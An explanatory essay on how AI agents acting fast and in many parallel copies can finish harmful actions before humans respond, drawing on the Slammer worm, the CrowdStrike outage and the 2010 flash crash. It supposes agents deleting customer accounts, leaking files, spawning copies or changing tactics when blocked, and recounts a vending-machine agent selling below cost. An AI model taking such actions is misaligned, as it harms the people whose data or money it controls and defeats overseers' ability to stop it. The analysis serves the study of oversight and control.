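# Machine speed and parallel scale of AI action beyond human reaction time

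## Human response time, machine speed and many copies at once

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and manage purchases. An agent can finish a damaging series of actions before anyone notices the first one, and its operator can run thousands of copies of the same model, called instances, at once.

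Speed and copying both caused trouble long before AI agents existed. A computer worm spread across the internet within minutes in 2003, and on 6 May 2010 American share prices fell and recovered within about half an hour while trading programs did much of the buying and selling. So it is an open question whether fast agents in large numbers create a new kind of risk or only enlarge an old one. The answer matters for planning because more of the usual precautions (more staff on call, quicker alarms, tighter limits) should contain a larger version of an old risk, but some of them will not work against a new kind, however much money is spent on them.

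Agents are not always fast. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how the agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked and ended the month at a loss. People had weeks to step in, and the sums were trivial. Whether an agent acts faster than its supervisors can respond depends on what it has access to, how many copies are running and, above all, how long the supervisors take.

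### How long people and machines take

Reaction time is how long one person takes to respond to a signal. In the simplest case, pressing a button when a light comes on, it is about a quarter of a second. It is longer when the person has to choose between several responses, and much longer when the signal is unfamiliar and the person must first work out what it means. In most incidents the important delay is the response time, which is longer because it includes everything that has to happen before an organisation stops something.

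| Event | Typical time |
|---|---|
| A trading program responds to a price change | microseconds to milliseconds |
| A person presses a button when a light comes on | about a quarter of a second |
| An AI agent takes one action | a second to several minutes |
| A person works out what an unfamiliar alarm means | many seconds to hours |
| An organisation stops a harmful process | minutes to weeks |

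These figures are orders of magnitude, and it may surprise some readers that the AI agent is not the fastest on the list. A language model writes its output one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. A model that generates 100 tokens a second and writes 500 of them before each action needs five seconds to produce the step, and then it waits for the tool to finish. A trading program that responds in a millisecond is five thousand times as fast, and one that responds in a microsecond is five million times as fast. A person watching a single agent's screen could often keep up with it, but usually nobody is watching or there are too many screens to follow.

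Response time has four parts: detecting that something is wrong, understanding what it is, deciding what to do, and acting. Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's customer accounts starts deleting them. An alarm goes off after five minutes. The engineer on call spends ten minutes reading logs before she sees that the deletions come from an agent and not from customers. She spends another ten finding a manager who will agree to shut down a system that the sales department relies on, and five cutting off the agent's access. The response takes 30 minutes even though the company has an alarm, a competent engineer on duty and a manager who can be reached by phone.

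A kill switch lets a person or program stop a system at once. In the example, it would save at most the last five minutes. The other 25 were spent noticing the problem, diagnosing it and getting permission to act, and a better switch would not shorten those steps unless a program were allowed to press it. Outside authorities are slower still. Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that the European Union's AI Act relies on intermittent oversight, which does not equip regulators to intervene in what agents are doing. An authority that inspects a system every few months can take months just to detect a problem.

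### Harm before the stop

Two simple formulas connect these delays with damage. In the first, a fixed number of instances act at a steady rate:

**H = N × r × T**

H is the number of harmful actions before the stop, N the number of instances, r the rate at which each one acts and T the response time. The second formula describes a process that grows by doubling, such as a worm that copies itself from each infected computer to others:

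**H = N₀ × 2^(T/d)**

Here H is the size of the process when it is stopped, N₀ is its size at the start and d is the doubling time. Both formulas need a ceiling because a process eventually runs out of targets, money, access or computing budget. The most harm it can do before then is its reach, R. The real figure is the smaller of R and the formula's result.

If an agent acts once every 10 seconds and humans take 30 minutes to stop it, it completes 180 actions first. A thousand such agents complete 180,000. A process that starts from one copy and doubles every minute would pass a billion copies in the same half hour, though in practice it would hit a limit well before then.

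The cap on total losses affects the outcome more than the exponent does. Suppose the company in the example has 100,000 accounts. A single agent deleting one every 10 seconds would need eleven and a half days to delete them all, so a 30-minute response would save nearly all of them. A thousand agents would finish in just under 17 minutes, as would the process that doubles every minute. In both cases, a 30-minute response would save nothing, and neither would a 20-minute response, even if the company spent heavily to make it ten minutes faster.

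If the response time falls to 10 minutes, the thousand agents will have deleted 60,000 accounts, while the doubling process will have reached only 1,024. Early action helps far more against a doubling process than against a fixed number of agents, because the doubling process does nearly all of its damage in the last few doublings. The Slammer worm of 2003 at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, which left people very little time to act early.

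Machine speed is best defined as a pace at which harm can be complete before the human response time has passed, so no fixed number of actions per second qualifies. The lone agent in the example is far below machine speed, but a thousand copies of it are well past it, even though each copy is no faster than the original. Parallel scale, the number of instances acting at the same time, can therefore substitute for raw speed. This matters particularly for language-model agents because they are individually slow but easy to copy.

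The formulas treat every action as equally harmful, though one deleted backup may matter more than ten thousand deleted test files. Growth slows as targets become scarce, so it approaches the ceiling more gradually than the second formula implies. If an agent can start more instances of itself, the second formula applies instead of the first, with the agent's computing budget as the ceiling. The first formula also assumes that all N instances are doing the wrong thing at once, which needs its own explanation.

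### What grows when copies multiply

People who worry about the scale of AI agents may mean any of four things: more actions, failures that affect many copies at once, coordination between copies, or more output than anyone can review. Each calls for a different safeguard, and people arguing about scale often misunderstand each other because one means more actions and another means coordination.

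The simplest case is an increase in the number of actions, which N × r × T describes. Ten times as many agents do ten times the work and, if they go wrong, ten times the damage. Limiting the rate of actions or the number of instances addresses this directly, but also blocks useful work.

Correlated failure means that many copies fail in the same way at once because they share a design. Suppose that each of a thousand agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading an instruction badly. If the errors are independent, about one agent will go wrong on average, and the chance that ten or more do so together is around one in ten million. If the errors all come from one shared flaw, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that every agent goes wrong together, and otherwise none do. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a company that plans only for the average will be prepared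 for independent errors but not for all thousand agents failing at once.

The July 2024 failure at CrowdStrike was of this shared kind, though it involved no AI agents. CrowdStrike is an American security firm whose software monitors computers for signs of an attack. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the firm changed that software. New versions of the program went through manual and automated tests, then a staged release, first inside the company and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small configuration files, which describe new attack behaviour for the program to detect, went out faster, with an automatic check but no staggered rollout. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the firm sent out a configuration file with faulty data, which the automatic check had missed because of a bug. Staff had some reason to trust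 the check, since they had stress-tested that type of file in March and four earlier files of the type had caused no trouble. On Windows computers that received the faulty file, the program tried to read memory outside its bounds and the whole machine crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes, which is quick for a large organisation. Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* that, by Microsoft's estimate, the file had affected 8.5 million devices by then. That was under one per cent of all Windows machines, and an average of about 109,000 a minute.

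The stop also did nothing for the machines that were already down. Administrators had to apply the fix by hand on each computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Many systems came back within hours. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) put the share of its Windows sensors online at more than 97 per cent on 24 July. Its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) put the share at about 99 per cent on 29 July, ten days after the crash, which was within the normal weekly variation of about one per cent. These figures overstate the recovery somewhat because they include the many machines that never crashed. The stop took 78 minutes and repairs took up to ten days, but neither formula has a term for how long the damage lasts.

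Afterwards the firm promised to send such files to a small group of machines first and to widen the release in steps while it monitored the results. In the first formula, a staggered rollout keeps N small during T, so people don't have to respond faster. An operator can do the same with a new model or a new instruction for its agents, and the case for doing so is strong because instances of one model share everything that training put into them. They are less alike than copies of a configuration file, though, because they see different inputs and models usually pick their words with some randomness. A flaw that makes one instance fail will therefore make many others fail, but probably not all.

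The crashed computers did not need to communicate, since each failed alone in the same way, but some copies can also coordinate. Copies that can exchange messages may divide a task, share what one has found and carry on when another stops. The product of N and r then understates what they can do, because a discovery by one instance raises the rate of all the others. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly distinguishes harm from a single agent from harm that arises when several interact and no one agent is the cause, and recommends that risk managers map the interactions between agents. The natural safeguard is to isolate the copies from one another. A limit on each agent's rate would not address this, since every agent could stay within its limit while the group did something that none could do alone.

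Agents can cause problems by producing more output than people can review, even when nothing fails. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each action, she needs an hour and a half to check the 180 actions one agent takes in half an hour, so a single busy agent produces three times what she can check. A thousand agents would take 180,000 actions in that half hour, and checking them would take her 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. She can check a sample, hand part of the checking to another program, or approve actions without reading them. The resulting harm may be quite slow, as when faulty software stays in use for a year because nobody had time to look at it.

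### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, argued in a Chicago lecture in December 1959 that slow people may lose control of fast machines. He published the argument in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but understanding takes time, and the machine may finish its task long before they get there. Their criticism would then be correct but too late to be useful, and he compared them with a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. He therefore rejected the common belief that a machine's makers can always step in and change its course because nothing comes out of it except what someone has put in.

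Wiener's more interesting point was that people need feedback to control a machine, and the power to stop it is of little use if they don't know it needs stopping. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Likewise, Wiener wrote, when a machine handles its data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". A kill switch therefore shortens only the last part of a response, and doesn't speed up the detection and understanding that must come first.

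In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is not especially fast, but the owner takes longer to respond than his money lasts. It therefore makes sense to define machine speed relative to human response time rather than in actions per second. Wiener's more general claim is that trouble arises wherever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster.

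He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. This advice is sound but hard to follow. CrowdStrike, for example, did check its file beforehand, but the check failed.

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Samuel had written the checkers program that was Wiener's main evidence that machines can outgrow their makers. It had learned to beat him after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces with cuts. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Apart from the occasional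 malfunction, he held, a machine produces only what people have put into it.

Samuel's argument about where a machine's aims come from has force against Wiener's talk of slaves who come to dominate their masters, but it does not answer the argument about time. The bottle factory has no will either, yet its owner is ruined because it carries out his instruction exactly and he notices too late. Even if Samuel is right, we still need to know how long it takes to spot a bad instruction and withdraw it.

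Two decades later, Samuel was no less critical of Wiener. In draft comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani in March 1981, he called Wiener's later concern with automation an almost paranoid obsession, judged his fears largely unjustified, and complained that people who followed Wiener blamed the computer for human failings (Samuel, 1981). In the same draft he wrote that the computer was a million times as fast as the brain, so he plainly did not think speed alone made machines dangerous. He added that most people in the early 1950s, including Wiener, had underestimated how hard it would be to connect computers to the physical world, and that this difficulty had slowed the automatic factory.

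That remark is the strongest sceptical argument in the exchange because it points to the limit in the formulas. A very fast machine can do little if it has little access to the world, and most computers had little access for three decades after 1950. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past alarms over technology, counts Wiener among the prophets whose prophecies did not come true. That is fair on the dominance of machines over people, but less fair on timing. The protection that Samuel described came from the difficulty of connecting computers to things, whereas an AI agent is connected from the start, through its software tools, to whatever accounts, files and other computers its operator has given it.

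### A test for a new kind of risk

Wiener and Samuel could talk past each other partly because they had no agreed way to tell a new danger from a larger version of an old one. A usable test is whether some safeguard stops working altogether, or only works less well, when agents become faster or more numerous.

Weakened oversight can look like oversight that has stopped working, but the two differ in whether extra effort helps. A reviewer who can read one action in a thousand is a weak safeguard, but adding a second reviewer would catch about twice as many errors. At the company with 100,000 accounts, a thousand runaway agents and a 30-minute response, cutting the response to 20 minutes would save no accounts, because a human stop that takes longer than 17 minutes has no effect on the outcome.

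Even in that case, the stop does not fail altogether, because stopping at 10 minutes would still save some accounts. The safeguard has failed for good only if the harm is complete before the fastest response people can achieve. An organisation that must detect, understand, decide and act needs at least a few minutes. One alert person with a finger on the switch, watching for a single unmistakable signal, needs about a quarter of a second, but runaway agents seldom produce such a signal.

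To count as a new kind of risk, agents would also have to defeat a safeguard that worked against earlier fast systems, such as an automatic limit that trips within milliseconds without human action. If a fast worm had already made human intervention useless in 2003, then agents that do the same have extended an old failure to more places, which may still be serious.

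## The Slammer worm of 2003

The Slammer worm, sometimes called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked computers running Microsoft's database program SQL Server or its desktop version, and could infect them without anyone opening a file. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, estimated that it reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines.

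In July 2002, security researcher David Litchfield discovered the flaw that Slammer later exploited. Microsoft released a fix before the flaw became public, so the owners of the infected machines had about six months to install it before the worm spread.

Moore and colleagues tracked the worm by monitoring unused blocks of internet addresses, where its packets stood out because there was almost no other traffic. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, since errors in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies from trying a monitored address. The researchers couldn't tell exactly when each machine was infected, so they estimated the ten-minute figure from the volume of the worm's traffic. Updegrove (2003), in *Fwd*, an email to a mailing list for university security staff, reported that log files at the University of Texas were consistent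 with that estimate.

### Sixteen doublings

Each copy of Slammer picked an internet address at random, sent itself there in one small packet and went on to the next address without waiting for a reply. Nearly all of these packets were wasted, but each took almost no time to send. Code Red, a worm that had infected Microsoft web servers in July 2001, was slower because it had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. A machine infected with Slammer could try addresses as fast as its internet connection allowed, averaging about 4,000 a second early on.

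That rate is enough to explain how fast the worm grew. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines, roughly one packet in 57,000 would hit one. At 4,000 packets a second, an infected machine would find its first victim after about 14 seconds. Each victim starts searching at once, so the number of infected machines would double sooner, about every 10 seconds. An earlier analysis, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), reported a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one, during the first minute. The small gap would be expected if more than 75,000 machines were vulnerable.

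One infected machine becomes 65,536 after sixteen doublings and 75,000 after a fraction of another. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, unhindered growth would have reached every target in 2 minutes and 18 seconds.

The same researchers estimated that Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes. At that rate, it would have needed ten hours to grow as much. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted a faster rate to data from the July outbreak, with each infected machine initially finding 1.8 others an hour, which implies a doubling about every 23 minutes. By either estimate, Slammer spread well over a hundred times as fast.

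### Why the growth slowed

Slammer actually took several minutes longer than the doubling formula implies. One reason applies to any worm that chooses its targets at random. As more machines become infected, more of its packets go to machines that already have it. The standard equation for this comes from the study of epidemics:

**da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)**

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K is the initial rate at which one infected machine finds new victims. When a is close to zero, the last term is close to one and the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals. When half the vulnerable machines have the worm, half of the hits on vulnerable machines land on ones that are already infected. Growth tails off as a approaches one, which gives an S-shaped curve.

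The table applies this equation to Slammer, starting from one infected machine among 75,000 and using the measured doubling time.

| Share of vulnerable machines infected | Time since the first infection |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 min 21 s |
| 10 per cent | 1 min 51 s |
| 50 per cent | 2 min 18 s |
| 90 per cent | 2 min 45 s |
| 99 per cent | 3 min 14 s |

Running short of targets would have delayed the worm by less than a minute. Most of the remaining delay came from congestion. The infected machines sent so many packets that they filled their connections, and some networks shut down under the load. Moore and colleagues found that the worm's traffic matched the epidemic curve very closely and then abruptly levelled out. It reached its full rate, a little over 55 million packets a second across the internet, after about three minutes. If 75,000 machines had each kept up the early average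 of 4,000 packets a second, the total would have been 300 million. Each new copy added little traffic because it had to share a crowded connection with older ones.

### What the worm damaged

Slammer only copied itself, and most of the harm came from its traffic. One infected machine could fill a whole site's internet connection and cut off every other computer there. The load also crashed some of the routers and switches that direct data between networks. Airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and the terminals on which staff entered data about emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington, failed too. Most of the companies that run the internet's main long-distance links seem to have stayed online throughout.

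Slammer infected 75,000 computers within minutes, but what it did to them depended on the code its authors had chosen to include. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who analysed the worm, said in a San Diego Supercomputer Center press release that its authors could have erased the hard drives of infected machines with a slightly larger version.

The congestion also made the worm easy to notice. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped sending packets once it had infected every machine it could, then stayed on those machines to do harm later. If Slammer had stopped sending packets after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

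### How fast a response had to be

People responded to Slammer quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking its packets within an hour. They were also lucky that the packets were easy to recognise and used a channel few important services needed, so the filters blocked almost nothing else. But even the earliest filters went up long after the worm had infected nearly all of its targets. Slammer needed about 16 doublings to do that, and an hour is long enough for more than 400.

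The filters relieved the congestion and so limited how long the damage lasted, but they did not limit the number of infected machines. The worm stopped spreading because it had almost nothing left to infect. People had no practical way to contain it once it was released, and the researchers concluded that defences against such worms would have to be automatic.

Staniford and colleagues had predicted this the year before. They simulated worms spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm that tried 100 addresses a second, ten times as many as their simulated version of Code Red, infected nearly all the machines in under an hour. More efficient ways of choosing targets cut that to about 15 minutes. They calculated that a worm whose author had located the targets in advance could infect almost every vulnerable server in less than 30 seconds. At the time, experts identified new worms mainly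 by emailing one another on a few mailing lists, which took hours at best. These were simulations and estimates, but Slammer confirmed the general warning even though it chose its targets at random and used none of the more efficient methods.

The same paper also described a much slower danger. A worm that spread only through the ordinary traffic between computers would produce no unusual pattern for anyone to notice. The paper estimated from a university's records of file-sharing traffic that such a worm might take over about nine million computers in a month, if one flaw affected them all. A faster decision or a better filter would be little help until somebody noticed the worm.

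They proposed a computing counterpart to the American Centers for Disease Control, with sensors across the internet to detect outbreaks and programs to isolate them. They admitted that this raised awkward questions about who would control those programs and who would pay if they blocked the wrong traffic.

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues worked out how fast and how widespread such a defence would need to be. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine trying 10 addresses a second. They measured response time from the infection of a machine to when the block took effect. They ran each case at least 100 times. Because a few early chance hits can put a worm far ahead of its average, they judged a defence by how it did in a bad run, one worse than 95 per cent of the others. After four hours without any defence,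 the simulated worm had infected 55 per cent of the machines in an average run and as many as 80 per cent in a bad one.

They compared two ways to block the worm. If the defence blocked all traffic from machines known to be infected, it had to respond within 20 minutes to keep the infection to 1 per cent after a day. If it blocked traffic containing the worm's code, it had two hours. The second method allowed more time because one description of the worm was enough to block every copy, whereas a list of infected machines went out of date with each new infection. This advantage depends on the copies looking alike. An attacker can vary them, and AI agents that change tactics when blocked would weaken the advantage further.

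To keep a worm from infecting more than 10 per cent of the machines, defenders using content filtering had to respond within 18 minutes if it tried 100 addresses a second, and within two minutes if it tried 1,000. In the model, a worm's growth depends on the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the rate at which each copy tries addresses, so Slammer's 75,000 machines at 4,000 addresses a second were equivalent to 360,000 at about 830. That allows a response time of a little over two minutes.

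All these figures assume that every computer on the internet takes part in the defence. The researchers then simulated more realistic defences on a map of the internet's actual connections. Even Code Red, with a two-hour response, reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day when filters protected the customers of three-quarters of all networks. Filters at the 40 largest internet service providers kept it below 5 per cent, because most traffic between other networks passes through those providers' networks.

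Even the 100 largest providers could not keep infection by a worm ten times as fast below 18 per cent, however quickly they responded. Their filters covered 99.7 per cent of the routes between networks, but the worm kept spreading through the rest.

An automatic filter can also do damage. Moore and colleagues noted that if Slammer had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it could have caused more disruption than the worm did. An engineer with an hour can check for that before she turns on a filter, but a program that has to act within two minutes must get it right without her. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand how much legitimate traffic the program may block.

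### When more speed makes no difference

Code Red spread more slowly than Slammer but appears to have infected far more machines. It reached more than 359,000 in under 14 hours, and Moore, Shannon and claffy's *Code-Red* cites an estimate that the outbreak and the strains that followed cost more than $2.6 billion. The main reason Code Red infected more machines is that more computers had the flaw it used. Each worm's speed determined how soon it reached the limit set by the number of vulnerable machines.

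Once a worm can infect all the machines it is able to before anyone responds, making it faster does not increase the number it infects. If Slammer had needed 30 seconds instead of ten minutes, it would have infected the same computers, still before the first filters were in place. As with the company's 100,000 accounts, a somewhat faster human response would not have helped either.

A worm's speed still matters against an automatic defence. A filter that covered the whole internet and took effect after one minute would have stopped Slammer at about 130 machines, but it would have been useless against a worm that finished spreading in 30 seconds.

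The other remedy is to fix the machines before the worm arrives. If half of the vulnerable machines had received Microsoft's fix in time, each Slammer packet would have been half as likely to hit a target, and the worm's doubling time would have risen to about 17 seconds. That is still far too fast for people to stop, but the fixed machines would have been safe no matter how late the response was.

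Staniford and his co-authors saw this effect when Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001. Each infected machine initially infected about 0.7 new machines an hour, down from 1.8 in July, and they inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in 11 days. Those owners had just been through a much-publicised outbreak. Slammer had no such outbreak before it to prompt owners to act, and at least 75,000 machines still lacked the fix six months after its release.

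A third option was to limit in advance how fast any computer could contact new addresses. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal for such a cap by Matthew Williamson of HP Laboratories, which most legitimate users would hardly notice. Caps on every machine could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, though the number of infections would still grow by doubling. At a tenth of its speed, Slammer would have doubled every 85 seconds and taken about 23 minutes to cover its targets. Administrators who took most of an hour would still have been too late, but an automatic filter would have had about 20 minutes to act instead of two.

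## The stock market flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash that hit American markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 came from many different programs trading with one another, whereas Slammer was one program running on 75,000 machines. Most of the trading programs seem to have worked as their owners intended. Share prices were already lower that day because of the debt crisis in Europe. They fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The main indices closed about 3 per cent down.

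The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash. Their staffs' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes what happened.

### A sale tied to trading volume

The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and one contract was then worth about $55,000. At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The regulators' staff did not name the company, but officials identified it to the *New York Times* as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints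 the *Times* story and the staff's summary.

The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. This rule is reasonable when heavy trading means that many people want to buy. The company had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year, but with a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours in that earlier sale, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

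The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually held, and began selling them at 2:41. They also traded heavily with one another. If fast traders pass one contract along ten times, trading volume rises by ten contracts even though no one has bought it to keep. The fund's program counted these trades as volume and sold faster.

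| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic system pauses E-Mini trading, with buy orders left for fewer than 1,050 contracts |
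| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

In those 14 seconds before the pause, the fast traders accounted for about half of all E-Mini trading. Trading looked heavier than it had all day, even though the market was running out of buyers.

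This would have been hard to see from outside. The SEC official Gregg Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, reported that buy orders for about 100,000 contracts were waiting in the E-Mini that morning. The number was below 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 by 2:40, and 1,000 within about four more minutes. But the orders closest to the current price, which other traders could see, stayed stable through most of the afternoon. The shortage was in orders further from the current price, and investigators found it afterwards, when they had the whole order book. Wiener's warning about missing feedback applies here. A trader watching the usual signs of a healthy market (heavy volume and a small gap between buying and selling prices) would have had little reason to stop.

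### Why buyers left the share market

On 6 May, the selling spread from Chicago to the share markets through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from small price differences between markets. When the E-Mini became cheap, they bought it and sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 companies and itself trades like a share. Such trades normally keep prices in line across markets.

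Buyers of shares then became scarce too. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved beyond a set limit, so that staff could assess the situation. At about 2:45 many of these systems paused. Staff had to decide whether the prices were real or an error in the data, whether the exchanges might later cancel one side of their trades and leave them exposed, and whether they had already reached their own limits on losses. Several firms told CFTC and SEC staff that they had feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

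Each pause was prudent for the firm that used it, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers the market needed. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half stays seated, so that many people can't see the field. A safeguard that works for one firm can make matters worse when many firms use it without coordination, which is a reason against having every fast system switch itself off when something looks odd.

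The household goods company Procter & Gamble shows how much the confusion mattered. Its shares were down 23 per cent in one minute and 36 per cent in the next, when almost 500,000 shares changed hands. They then rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes. Berman pointed out that $25 million of buying at the 23 per cent discount might have absorbed the sales, and that anybody who bought would have made a large profit almost at once. The money was available, but the people who controlled it did not know what was happening and lacked the confidence to act.

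A few shares had no serious buyers. Market makers, the firms that undertake to offer both a buying and a selling price throughout the day, often met this duty with stub quotes, prices so extreme that they expected nobody to trade at them. Once the real orders had gone, customers' instructions to sell at the best available price were filled at stub quotes of a cent a share, and some instructions to buy were filled at $100,000. Many of the sales came from stop-loss orders, which small investors had placed in advance to sell automatically if a share fell too far.

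### What the five-second pause did

The E-Mini's price stopped falling and began to recover when an automatic control at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds, without any human decision. The exchange had designed the control, called Stop Logic, to prevent a cascade of falling prices. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers placed orders.

The pause did not require anyone to work out the cause of the crash, which nobody could have done in five seconds. The exchange had chosen the limit beforehand, and its system measured the price and triggered the pause automatically. Researchers had called for this kind of automatic response after Slammer, and the exchange had it running in time.

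The pause may have caused the recovery, since prices turned so soon after it, but this is one event with nothing to compare it to, and prices might have turned anyway once they were low enough to attract buyers. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in the five or six minutes after it, while the price was rising. It was selling more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, so the market could absorb the order once buyers had returned. The recovery therefore depended on buyers returning. The pause is a plausible reason they did, since it gave traders a moment to place orders without having to race anyone, but the figures would look much the same if low prices had brought them back.

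The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), went further the day after the staff findings came out, urging regulators to require similar pauses across all markets. It had an interest in showing that its own market had behaved well and the share markets had not, but the times of the trades support at least part of its account. Shares in Procter & Gamble and Accenture were still falling while the E-Mini was rising. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading in both shares, but orders could go to other exchanges that had not slowed and had fewer buyers. According to CME Group, Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, more than a minute after New York had slowed trading in it. A stop in one place works poorly if the activity can move elsewhere, which is also how incomplete internet filters failed in the simulations of worm defences.

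### The cancelled trades

That evening the exchanges agreed on a common rule. They would cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60 per cent or more away from the share's last price at or before 2:40. The rule covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, many of them on behalf of small investors. (Earlier testimony by the SEC put the number of securities at 286.)

About two billion shares changed hands in those 20 minutes, more than 98 per cent of them within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. But the rule did not cover every large loss. Someone who sold Procter & Gamble shares at their low had no claim to a cancellation and lost 36 per cent of the shares' value to the buyer.

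Even so, the exchanges could undo the worst of the damage within hours because they had complete records and authority over both parties to each trade, and because money and shares can be returned. CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their computers one by one. A company whose AI agent has deleted its data or sent confidential files to a stranger may be unable to reverse the action.

### The dispute over causes

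The staff account gives the fund's order a central role, and the trading figures partly support this. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold more than 80,000 E-Mini contracts, while those who wanted to add to theirs bought about 50,000. The fund's 35,000 contracts were slightly more than the difference of about 30,000. However, removing the order from the totals doesn't show what would have happened without it, because other investors were reacting to a price fall that the order had helped cause and would have traded differently.

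*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010; final version 2017) used CFTC records that identified the account behind each E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. It concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. On an ordinary day, these firms often buy the last few contracts on offer at one price just before the price rises, or sell to the last few buyers just before it falls. This speeds up price changes by a few milliseconds and makes trading more expensive for slower traders, including traditional market makers, who may then keep smaller holdings and be less able to absorb a large sale. The practice does little harm in a calm market, but when prices are already falling, it uses up the remaining buyers sooner.

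They also found that the fast traders did not dramatically change their strategies during the crash. Because the same behaviour had been harmless earlier that week, testing each program under normal conditions would not have revealed the danger. Berman's figures for shares are consistent with this. Seventeen fast firms made up 40 to 50 per cent of trading by value, about their usual proportion, and in the run-up to 2:45 they moved from neutral to selling, roughly in step with everyone else. He thought the evidence contradicted both those who blamed these firms for the crash and those who credited them with steadying prices.

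These accounts are not independent. Kirilenko worked at the CFTC, and the staff based part of their account on an early version of his team's analysis. The team could not directly measure how much fast trading costs market makers because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after the team first published.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen, in a 2019 paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, place more weight on the link between markets. While arbitrage works, E-Mini sellers can in effect also draw on buyers of SPY and individual shares. They present evidence that this link broke down around the steepest part of the fall, leaving E-Mini sellers with only the few buyers in their own market. Trading firms, however, told regulators that they were still buying the E-Mini and selling shares at the time. Both accounts can be true if some firms continued this trading in amounts too small to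 keep prices aligned.

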